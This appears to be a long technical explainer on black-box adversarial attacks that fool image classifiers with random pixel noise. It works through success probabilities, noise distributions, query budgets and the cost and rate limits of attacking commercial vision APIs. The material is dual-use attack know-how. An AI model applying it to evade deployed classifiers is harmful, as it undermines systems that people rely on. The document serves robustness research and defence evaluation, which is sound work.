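# Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers by Random Perturbation: Choice of Noise, Perturbation Size, Visibility and Number of Queries

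## What a query-only attacker can see and do

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", usually with a confidence score. Someone can change the label by altering the pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same object. The most direct way to find such an alteration is to use the classifier's internals to compute which pixels matter. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has little information beyond the classifier's answers to the images they send. One of the simplest attacks they can try is to change the pixels at random.

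A digital image is a list of n pixel values. A greyscale pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three (red, green and blue). Here the values are scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A classifier is a function that takes these n numbers and returns a score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Some classifiers return raw scores of any size, called logits. Others return probabilities that add up to 1, which the softmax formula computes from the logits.

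An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. If an attacker paints over the cat in a photo, the classifier is not wrong to stop labeling it "cat". Experimenters cannot ask a person to check thousands of test images, so they cap the size of the change instead. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) say that the cap is meant to keep the true label unchanged.

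An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong label, chosen beforehand. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is never harder. It is also the natural goal for an attack that uses random noise.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of such attacks. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies adversarial examples as "evasion", meaning attacks on a finished model, as opposed to "poisoning", which corrupts the training. It traces evasion back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The modern form dates from 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to compute the changes to inputs for neural networks and other models. NIST (2026) released a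 new draft on November 9, open for comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and NIST describes the draft's terminology as consistent with the existing literature.

### Full access, scores only, label only

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, a list of n numbers, one per pixel value, showing how fast a score would change if that value rose a little. The gradient points in a promising direction, so the attacker doesn't need to guess at random. Vassilev and colleagues call the assumption of full knowledge very strong, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

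A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier's internals and has only query access: they can submit images and see the predictions. The most important factor is how much information each prediction reveals. A score-based attack uses the classifier's confidence scores, while a label-only attack, which NIST and much of the literature call decision-based, uses only the predicted class. Some black-box attackers use a separate method that may need no queries to the target. They train a substitute model, attack it with full access and hope the result carries over to the target.

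An attacker who sees scores can learn much more from a query than one who sees only labels. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", its second choice. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others, here 0.50. The attacker adds some noise and the scores move to 0.66 and 0.23, which reduces the margin to 0.43. An attacker who sees these scores knows that the noise helped and can build on it. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier prefers another class, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts a score-based attack as successful. According to Javeri and colleagues, score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often.

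Commercial services return scores. In a sample response in Google Cloud's documentation for its image-labelling service, the label "Street" has a score of 0.87294734, and eight decimal places are enough to detect the small effect of a small change to the image. Amazon's service returns a confidence score for everything it identifies, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*. However, Google's response lists only the labels the service detected, whereas most research attacks assume access to the scores for all classes.

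### The size of a change

A perturbation is a list of changes to add to an image's pixel values. For example, an attacker could add the perturbation (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03) to an image with three pixel values, (0.20, 0.50, 0.98). Two measures of a perturbation's size recur throughout the literature.

The maximum change ε (also called the l-infinity limit) is the most the attacker may change any single value. A perturbation that changes each of three values by 0.03 needs an ε of at least 0.03. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here that is √(3 × 0.0009), or about 0.052. The perturbation (+0.05, 0, 0) has nearly the same length, 0.05, but exceeds an ε of 0.03 because the whole change falls on one value. So which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the measure used.

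The third value in the example would become 1.01, but pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the attacker has to clip the result by setting any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0. This reduces the third change to +0.02 and the length of the perturbation to about 0.047. Clipping has little effect on an image of mid-range greys, but a large effect on one with large areas of pure black or white, because about half of the random changes in those areas would push pixels out of range.

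Real images have many more than three values. If each of an image's n values changes by exactly ε, the l2 norm of the change is ε times the square root of n. Most experiments in this field use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The limits in the table come from experiments in *GRAPE* (2026) for MNIST and in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

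| Dataset | Image size | n | Maximum change ε | Greatest l2 norm under that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, as the classifier Inception-v3 takes it | 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 0.05 | 25.9 |

Ordinary image files store brightness in 255 steps, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down. ImageNet has no single n because classifiers shrink its photographs to different sizes; 224 by 224 is also common and gives n = 150,528. Some papers count pixel positions instead of pixel values. For example, *GRAPE* gives the dimension of CIFAR-10 as 1,024, without counting the three colours separately.

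The limits on perturbation size vary widely. For CIFAR-10, *GRAPE* allows a maximum change of 0.2, more than six times the 8/255 that Krone and colleagues call typical. A query count therefore means very little without the limit the attack had to respect.

### Queries, budgets and success

A query is one image sent to the classifier and one answer received. A single step of an attack may involve several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* points out. Images sent in preparation also count as queries. For example, the attack of Krone and colleagues draws its perturbations from a normal distribution, which it adjusts afresh for every image with the help of a small network that learns to estimate how well a perturbation will work. The attack begins by trying five random perturbations to get training data for the network, which uses five queries.

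The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed per image before the attack counts as failed. Krone and colleagues set it at 10,000, which they describe as common practice, while the *GRAPE* experiments allow 2,000 or 4,000. The success rate is the share of originally correctly classified images for which the attack succeeds within its query budget and size limit. Images that the classifier already gets wrong are excluded because counting them as successes would inflate the rate. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Krone and colleagues attacked was right on 94.98% of the test images, and they ran their attacks on all 9,498 of those. On ImageNet they drew 1,000 correctly classified images, and SimBA, an older attack included for comparison, fooled Inception-v3 on 848 of them (84.8%) within 10,000 queries.

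Success rates are also less precise when a paper tests few images. The success curves in *GRAPE* use 50 images per dataset, so one more or one fewer success changes the rate by two percentage points. Average query counts need even more care, because some papers average over successful attacks only, while others count each failure as using the full query budget.

### What queries cost

In research papers, queries are free apart from computing time, but commercial services charge for them. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection as free for the first 1,000 images a month, $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million, and $1.00 per 1,000 beyond that. An attacker who spent a full budget of 10,000 queries on one image would pay $13.50. Attacking a thousand images this way in one month would cost about $12,500.

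Most images need nowhere near the full budget, at least with research classifiers. The median for the attack of Krone and colleagues on CIFAR-10 was 50 queries, or seven and a half cents at Google's price. (Nothing guarantees that Google's own classifier would give way as easily.)

Rate limits slow an attacker down but do little to stop one. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label-detection requests a minute by default and blocks any beyond that. At that rate, 10,000 queries take under six minutes, and the ten million queries in the thousand-image campaign take almost four days.

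Suspicion may be a more serious problem for the attacker, and it is much harder to measure. Anyone who looks at the logs could notice ten thousand nearly identical pictures from one account. A score-based attack also works by lowering the classifier's confidence, which can draw attention too. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe how customers can send low-confidence predictions to human reviewers. Some queries may therefore be riskier than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents label-only attacks that give more weight to the queries an attacker most wants to avoid. These attacks minimise the weighted total instead of the number of queries, and improve on earlier methods by up to 40% in some settings.

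### Why researchers run these attacks

Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimising anything. This single case suggests that real attackers try cruder methods first.

The stronger reason to use query attacks is to check measurements of robustness, because white-box attacks can overestimate it. Some defences leave the adversarial examples in place and only spoil the gradient, for instance by making it zero or random almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the classifier looks robust. Researchers have since broken several such defences by substituting an approximate gradient. A query attack offers a separate check because it uses only the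 classifier's outputs. If it finds adversarial examples within a size limit at which the white-box attack found none, the classifier is less robust than the white-box attack suggested. A failed query attack is weaker evidence, since it may only have run out of queries.

Defenders can also alter the scores that a classifier returns. Javeri and colleagues propose doing this to mislead score-based attackers while keeping the top label the same. A label-only attacker would see no difference, which is a good reason to test a defence with more than one kind of access.

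### Four choices, and four ways to use a random draw

An attacker who perturbs images at random must choose which distribution to sample the pixel changes from, how large to make them, how visible they may be and how many queries to make. A larger perturbation should need fewer queries, but people are more likely to notice it. Visibility also depends on more than size, because two perturbations with the same ε or the same l2 norm can look quite different. A person may also notice noise on a photograph and still name the object without hesitation. Switching to another kind of noise of the same size does not in itself require more queries, so any gain from a better distribution has almost no drawback for the attacker. Whether the gain is large depends on how the attacker uses the samples.

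Blind sampling draws each perturbation independently from the same distribution until the classifier makes a mistake. Gradient estimation adds a batch of small random perturbations to the current image and averages them, weighting each by the change in score it caused. This average approximates the gradient, which the attacker cannot compute directly. Random search tries one random change at a time and keeps it only if it moves the score in the attacker's favour. A boundary walk starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the label correct again.

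Gradient estimation and random search in these forms need scores. Blind sampling and boundary walks can manage with labels.

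## How often a single random perturbation fools a classifier

Blind sampling doesn't use the classifier's earlier outputs to choose the next perturbation, so the number of queries it takes depends only on p, the probability that one random perturbation makes the classifier err.

The usual choice is Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation is the noise level s. About two thirds of the changes are smaller than s, up or down, and about 95% are smaller than 2s. At s = 0.1, about two thirds of the pixel values move by less than a tenth of the way from black to white.

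How close the image already is to a mistake also matters. The boundary distance r measures this as the l2 length of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on that image. Computing p from r and s also requires the shape of the region where the errors lie. The half-space model assumes the simplest shape, in which the errors near the image fill everything beyond a flat plane at distance r. This is exact for a two-class classifier that compares a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold, and an approximation for a neural network.

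### The chance of success in one draw

Under the half-space model, a perturbation succeeds if it moves the image at least r in the direction straight towards the plane. Movement parallel to the plane makes no difference.

The direction towards the plane is a list of n weights, one per pixel value, whose squares add up to 1. To find how far a perturbation moves the image towards the plane, multiply each pixel change by its weight and add up the results. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is just s². With two pixel values and weights 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the variance is (0.36 + 0.64)s² = s². So the movement towards the plane follows the same bell curve as the change to a single pixel value, whichever way the plane faces and however many pixels the image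 has. Hence

p = Φ(−r/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Some values are Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) = 0.159, Φ(−2) = 0.023 and Φ(−4) = 0.00003. The minus sign works because the bell curve is symmetric: landing more than r/s standard deviations above the centre is exactly as likely as landing that far below it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation in reverse, to infer r from the error rate in noise.

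Under this formula, p stays below one half however strong the noise is, because a random perturbation is as likely to move the image away from the plane as towards it. The derivation ignores clipping, which somewhat weakens strong noise. It also assumes that pixel changes are independent. The formula therefore fails for noise with correlated neighbouring pixels, such as Perlin noise, but nearly holds for independent uniform noise or sign noise with the same s.

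### From one draw to many

Let E be the expected number of queries until the first success, with no limit on queries. The attacker makes one query, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves an expected E more to make. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The chance that N queries all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success within N queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, that lies at a boundary distance of r = 0.2:

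| Noise level s | r/s | p | Expected queries | Queries for a 95% chance | l2 norm of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.003% | 31,600 | 94,600 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 131 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15.9% | 6 | 18 | 11 |

An attacker who makes the expected number of queries, 44 at s = 0.1, has a 64% chance of success, and needs about three times as many for a 95% chance. With the common limit of 10,000 queries, success is practically certain at s = 0.1 but only 27% likely at s = 0.05.

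Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the expected number of queries by more than 99.8%, because the tail of the bell curve falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), where t = r/s. Doubling s halves t and so divides the exponent by four, here from 8 to 2. Even a 10% increase in noise, from 0.05 to 0.055, cuts the expected count from 31,600 to about 7,200, while going from 0.2 to 0.22 only cuts it from 6.3 to 5.5. Halving the noise from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the expected count to about 1.6 quadrillion. For this image, blind sampling goes from hopeless to easy within a narrow range of noise levels, and raising the noise far beyond that range helps little.

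### Why the noise is so much longer than r

A change of length 0.2 in the right direction is enough to fool the classifier on the image in the table. Random noise at s = 0.1 has length 5.5, almost 28 times as much, but fails 98% of the time because its length is spread over 3,072 directions, only one of which is useful. The noise typically moves the image by s in that direction, while its total length is s times the square root of n.

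For a fixed success chance, s has to be a fixed multiple of r, so the length of the noise grows as r times the square root of n. At p = 1%, the length is 12 times r for MNIST, 24 times for CIFAR-10 and 223 times for ImageNet pictures at the size Inception-v3 takes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers have this square-root-of-n gap between random noise and the best possible perturbation. They considered a sphere around the image, with a small cap of misclassified points cut off by the decision boundary, and calculated how large the sphere can grow before the cap takes up a given share of its surface. Their result accounted for the finding by Szegedy's group that neural networks withstood random noise but failed against far smaller perturbations chosen on purpose.

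A year later, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are partly random and partly deliberate. If someone picks m directions at random and then finds the best perturbation that combines only those, its length is about r times the square root of n/m. When m is 1% of n, which is about 31 directions for CIFAR-10, the perturbation is only ten times as long as r, so a modest amount of searching closes most of the gap between random and deliberate perturbations.

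Even a blind attacker can find a smaller adversarial perturbation by averaging successful ones. If the attacker draws at s = 0.1 until 100 draws have succeeded, which takes about 4,400 queries, and then averages those 100 perturbations, the average lies beyond the plane because each of them does. Their components parallel to the plane are independent and mostly cancel, so the length of that component shrinks by a factor of ten, from 5.5 to about 0.55. The average is an adversarial perturbation of length about 0.6. Ford and colleagues averaged many misclassified noisy images in this way on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier also misclassified the average, which was much closer to the original image than the noisy images were.

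### How flat the boundary really is

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space model on neural networks. The model gives the distance to the nearest error as r = −s × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so r = 2.33s at an error rate of 1%. For each test image, they looked for the noise level at which 1% of Gaussian perturbations caused an error. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD (projected gradient descent), a white-box attack that takes many small steps along the gradient, and compared its distance with the prediction.

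They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 classifier had adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. Most points lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained classifier was furthest from it, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

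This is good evidence about typical images but weaker evidence about individual ones, because each plotted point is the median of 50 images. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the distances it finds are upper limits on r. In this experiment, it searched only up to a distance of 1.

A photograph of a panda from ImageNet provides a test of the half-space model on a single image. At s = 0.08, the classifier labelled about 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the model predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. This is a decent prediction of distance, but the corresponding prediction of queries is much worse. If the boundary were a flat plane at 0.189, 0.9% of the draws, or one in 110, would cross it, but the actual rate was about one in 1,000. The steep tail, which is why extra noise helps so much, also magnifies any error in r, so the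 model is better at inferring distances from error rates than query counts from distances.

An untargeted attack found a much closer error for the same panda, changing its label to "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary there were a wide flat plane, 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Ford and colleagues give the rate only for "miniature poodle", so the example doesn't show whether the indri region is wide or a thin sliver that noise rarely hits.

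There are several known ways for the model to fail:

- **Curvature.** The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for curved boundaries requires a boundary that hardly bends. For r = 0.2 and n = 3,072, it requires that a ball of radius at least 3,072 could touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. The whole space of CIFAR-10 images measures only 55 from corner to corner. Their experiments on real networks nevertheless matched the predicted lengths closely, so the condition is sufficient for the result but evidently far stricter than necessary.
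- **Several wrong classes.** When the nearest error and a random error belonged to different classes, Ford and colleagues found slices of image space that looked nothing like a half-space. Strong noise can also carry an image across any of several boundaries, which raises p above the value for one plane.
- **Classifiers that round off small changes.** An adversarially trained MNIST classifier had apparently learned to apply a threshold to the pixel values, which wipes out small changes but not large ones. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier and did worse in noise. At s = 0.3 it was right on 78.2% of the images, against 96.9% for the ordinary one, so a blind attacker would have had an easier time with the supposedly robust model.

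A weaker relation holds for a boundary of any shape. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that among sets of equal Gaussian probability, half-spaces have the least probability within any given distance of them. If the classifier gets a share p of an image's noisy copies wrong, with p below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. At s = 0.1 and p = 2.3%, that distance is 0.2. So when a blind attacker discards a failed draw, it is often an image that lies 5.5 from the original but within 0.2 of a success.

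### Measured success of blind noise

The best-known trial on a commercial service is *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017). It used impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random share of the pixel values to pure black or pure white. The researchers started with a share of 5% and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the returned labels matched the original ones. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average and at most 35%. Each picture therefore needed fewer than three noisy queries on average and at most seven.

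The attack needed few queries because the noise was heavy. Replacing 14.25% of the values with black or white gives a root-mean-square change of at least 0.19 per value, about as much as the strongest noise in the table above. On an image of Inception-v3's input size, the l2 norm would be at least 98, while the limit of ε = 0.05 allows at most 25.9. The attack relied on people recognising objects through obvious speckle. Face detection withstood more noise, failing at an average of 23.8% in tests on 40 portraits. Gaussian noise gave similar results, and filtering out the noise before submitting the image restored most of the original labels.

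These results are for the service as it was on 7 April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described it as more robust to perturbations than before, though still easy to fool.

Blind noise succeeds much less often under the size limits that researchers usually set. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues used random perturbations as a baseline on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found them less successful than attacks that use the classifier's answers. Their single-step attack, which estimates the gradient, came close to 90% untargeted success with 200 to 800 queries. They count random perturbation as an attack with no queries because it learns nothing from the classifier, which makes the comparison a little unfair. An attacker allowed 200 queries could try 200 random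 perturbations instead, and for an image with p = 1%, at least one would succeed 87% of the time.

El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) report far higher success rates in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*. They added Gaussian noise to handwritten letters and tested four small classifiers of the kind that runs on phones. The noise succeeded 52 to 73% of the time on one dataset and 90 to 96% on the other. If the decision boundary near each letter were a single flat plane, the average rate could not exceed 50%, so the noise must have carried many letters across several boundaries or a strongly curved one. On the second dataset, two of the classifiers identified only about 3.5% of the noisy letters correctly, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet. The paper calls the perturbations almost imperceptible but gives no noise level, so its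 rates can't be compared with those of other studies.

Training on noise reduces errors but still leaves many. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on Gaussian noise and tested each at its training noise level. Accuracy was 96.0% with almost no noise (s = 0.00625), 90.4% at s = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. They also tested several published defences that only obscure the gradient. None of these improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness early.

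Storing noisy pictures as JPEG files can also increase a classifier's errors. An ImageNet classifier trained on noise was right on 57% of pictures with strong Gaussian noise, but on only 10% of a public version of the noisy pictures stored as JPEG files. Ford and colleagues attribute the whole drop to compression artefacts that people can barely see. An ordinary classifier's accuracy, averaged over five noise strengths, fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. An attacker who uploads JPEG files may therefore cause some extra errors without extra effort, mainly in classifiers that have learned to handle uncompressed noise.

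### Why an average hides what happens to one image

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent measurement of p as a by-product of a paper on software testing, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*. For each of four standard classifiers, they took 600 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and drew 2,000 perturbations per image, with each pixel change uniform between −16/255 and +16/255. On average, 14.4% to 17.6% of the perturbations caused an error, depending on the classifier.

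One draw in six or seven succeeds here, although the noise level is only s = 0.036. At that level, the formula gives about one success in 60 million draws for an image with r = 0.2. If the half-space model is even roughly right, the errors must come mostly from images much closer to the boundary, while many other images hardly ever produce an error.

The results for CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by matching it to short captions, support the same conclusion. The average error rate was 6.7% at ε = 8/255 and 9.4% at ε = 16/255. If all the images were the same distance from a flat boundary, doubling the noise would have raised the error rate from 6.7% to about 23%. The small rise makes sense if some images are so close to the boundary that even the weaker noise often pushes them across it, and most of the rest are too far away for either noise level to do so.

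Images differ in p because they differ in r, and the tail of the bell curve turns modest differences in r into enormous differences in p. Take four images at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all with noise at s = 0.1:

| Boundary distance r | p | Expected queries | Success within 100 queries | Success within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 6 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
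| 0.2 | 2.3% | 44 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 741 | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 31,600 | 0.3% | 27% |
| Average of the four | 4.6% | 8,100 | 51% | 82% |

The average success rate after 100 queries is 51%, and the average expected number of queries is about 8,100. Substituting the average p of 4.6% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N would instead give 99% success after 100 queries, and the same p would give 22 expected queries. When p differs between images, using its average always overestimates success and underestimates the number of queries, because the easy images are fooled within the first few queries and the rest are spent on hard images, for which p is far below the average.

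Real test sets are spread out in this way. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained and tested at s = 0.1, Ford and colleagues found that about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000. For the other 60%, blind sampling would take more than 1,000 queries on average. Even 2,000 draws per image, the number Xu and colleagues used, aren't enough to distinguish an image that is rarely misclassified from one that never is. An image misclassified once in 31,600 draws would show no error in 2,000 draws 94% of the time.

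An attacker with only one image to change has to estimate p, the probability that a random draw fools the classifier on that image, from the draws that fail. If 1,000 draws in a row fail at one noise level s, then p at that level is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the size limit allows more noise, raising s slightly at that point will probably take fewer queries than continuing at the same level.

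## Gaussian and uniform noise compared

The formula p = Φ(−r/s) was derived for Gaussian noise, but an attacker can also draw each pixel change uniformly from an interval, as many experiments do. Switching distributions can leave the expected number of queries almost unchanged or multiply it by more than 200,000. The effect depends mainly on whether the attacker has to keep the same noise level, the same perturbation length or the same largest change to any single pixel value.

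### Four ways to draw the noise

- Gaussian noise, as before: the attacker draws each pixel change independently from a bell curve with standard deviation s.
- Uniform noise: the attacker draws each change independently from the interval [−a, a], where all values are equally likely.
- A uniform direction on a sphere: the perturbation has a fixed l2 norm R, and all directions are equally likely.
- Sign noise: the attacker tosses a fair coin for each pixel value and changes it by +ε or −ε.

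To compare these, we need the noise level s of each. For uniform noise, the average of x² over [−a, a] is a²/3, so s = a/√3, or about 0.58a. For sign noise, every squared change is ε², so s = ε. On the sphere, the n squared changes add up to R² and have the same average, so s = R/√n.

The usual way to get a uniformly random direction is to draw a Gaussian vector and divide it by its length. This works because the vector's probability density is a product of n bell curves, proportional to exp(−(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/(2s²)), where δ₁ to δₙ are the pixel changes and s is the standard deviation of each. The sum in the exponent is the squared length, so perturbations of equal length are equally likely, whatever their direction. Uniform pixel changes fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards its faces, so diagonal directions come up more often.

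The length of a Gaussian vector also barely varies when n is large. At s = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the length averages 5.54 and is within 0.14 of that about 95% of the time, so for images, Gaussian noise is practically the same as noise drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere.

### Why the shape hardly matters at equal s

In the half-space model, the movement towards the plane is a weighted sum of the independent pixel changes, and its standard deviation is s whatever distribution they come from. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal unless a few terms dominate it, even if the terms themselves are not normal. So p is close to Φ(−r/s) for uniform noise and sign noise too.

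The approximation is very good for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Suppose the weights look like a random direction, so that thousands of pixel values matter. By the Edgeworth expansion, a standard refinement of the theorem, the success rate of uniform noise is then within 0.1% of the Gaussian rate at r/s = 2. At r/s = 4, uniform noise succeeds about 1% less often than Gaussian noise and sign noise about 2% less often, so an attacker who would need 31,600 queries with Gaussian noise would need about 31,900 with uniform noise.

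The argument fails when few pixels matter. Suppose a classifier depends on a single pixel value and makes a mistake once that value has risen by 0.2. At s = 0.1, uniform noise changes a value by at most about 0.17 and sign noise by at most 0.1, so neither can succeed. Gaussian noise exceeds 0.2 in 2.3% of draws and needs 44 queries on average, the same number as if all the pixels mattered.

The next table gives the expected number of queries at r = 0.2 and s = 0.1 for classifiers that depend on more and more pixel values. The weights are equal except in the last row, where they are random.

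| Pixel values that matter | Gaussian | Uniform | Sign noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| 2 | 44 | 59 | never succeeds |
| 3 | 44 | 48 | never succeeds |
| 10 | 44 | 45 | 93 |
| 3,072 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Uniform noise can succeed almost as often as Gaussian noise with as few as three pixel values, but more values are needed when success is rarer. For example, with ten equally weighted values and s = 0.05, Gaussian noise succeeds once in 31,600 draws, uniform noise once in about 182,000 and sign noise never.

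Bounded noise can succeed more often than Gaussian noise against a classifier of this kind. If the single-pixel classifier errs after a rise of 0.1, sign noise at s = 0.1 succeeds half the time, uniform noise 21% of the time and Gaussian noise 16%. Uniform and Gaussian noise succeed equally often when the required rise r is about 1.5 times s.

*A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables* (Bentkus and Dzindzalieta, 2013) proves that a weighted sum of random signs reaches any given threshold at most 3.178 times as often as a Gaussian variable does, if the squared weights add up to at most 1. A classifier that weighs two pixel values equally, with r = √2 × s, reaches this bound, so the constant can't be made smaller. Sign noise succeeds there when both signs are right, which happens 25% of the time, while Gaussian noise succeeds 7.9% of the time. On a flat boundary,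 replacing Gaussian noise with sign noise of the same s can therefore cut the expected queries to about a third at best, and can remove any chance of success at worst. Gaussian noise is the safer choice if the attacker doesn't know how many pixels matter and the change to each pixel isn't limited.

### The ranking under a limit on single changes

Most attacks must stay within a maximum change ε. Under this limit, the four draws differ in s, and the steep tail of the bell curve greatly magnifies these differences. The table assumes r = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and a classifier for which many pixels matter.

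| Noise | Actual s | r/s | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign noise | 0.100 | 2.0 | 44 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, larger changes cut to ±0.1 | 0.072 | 2.8 | 370 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.058 | 3.5 | 3,800 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, larger changes redrawn | 0.054 | 3.7 | 9,500 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 0.033, so that 3s = ε | 0.033 | 6.0 | 1 billion |

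Sign noise ranks first because it changes every pixel value by the full ε allowed. The mean square of a change within ±ε is at most ε², and only changes of exactly ±ε reach that limit. Sign noise is therefore the best choice for blind sampling under a maximum change, among independent draws that are equally likely to raise or lower a pixel value, as long as many pixels matter to the classification.

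Gaussian noise appears three times in the table, with results that range from 370 queries to a billion. Setting 3s = ε keeps 99.7% of the changes within the limit (about eight of 3,072 exceed it and must be cut to the limit), but most changes are then far smaller than they could be. Setting the standard deviation to ε and cutting larger changes to the limit works much better, because about a third of the changes are then exactly at the limit. A larger standard deviation brings the noise even closer to sign noise, and at 0.2 the expected count falls to about 100. Redrawing the excessive changes instead of cutting them makes the attack about 25 times slower, because it replaces the largest changes with smaller ones. A paper that reports only "Gaussian noise with ε = 0.1" omits the standard deviation and the treatment of excessive changes, which largely determine the query count.

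The usual random baseline is uniform noise on [−ε, ε], as defined by Kalaria (2022) in *BTP report*. The documentation of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, describes its noise attack as weak and says that it picks a random point within the attacker's reach. Part of this weakness comes from the choice of distribution. At the limit of ±16/255 that Xu and colleagues used, sign noise would fool a classifier on an image at r = 0.2 about once in 1,400 draws, compared with once in 60 million for their uniform noise. Testing robustness under a maximum change with uniform noise can therefore make a classifier look much safer against blind sampling than it is.

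The order reverses when the noises have equal s and are compared by their largest single change. At s = 0.1, the largest change is exactly 0.1 for sign noise and about 0.17 for uniform noise. For Gaussian noise, the largest of 3,072 changes is most likely near 0.36 and falls between 0.33 and 0.43 in 90% of draws. All three perturbations have an l2 norm of about 5.5, and each needs about 44 queries, so an attacker with a limit on the l2 norm alone can use any of them.

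### How the edges of the pixel range affect the comparison

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 is separate from any limit ε, and it affects some kinds of noise more than others. For a pixel value of 0.9 and s = 0.1, clipping reduces any change above +0.1 to +0.1. Gaussian noise then keeps 87% of its root mean square size, uniform noise 90% and sign noise 100%. On a pure black or white pixel, all three keep 71%, because clipping removes half of the changes.

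After clipping, the changes also no longer average zero. At s = 0.1, a black pixel becomes brighter by 0.040 on average with Gaussian noise, 0.043 with uniform noise and 0.050 with sign noise. The noise therefore includes the same faint brightening of dark areas in every draw. This brightening may move the image towards the boundary or away from it, and more queries don't average it out. This could matter for MNIST images, which are mostly black background.

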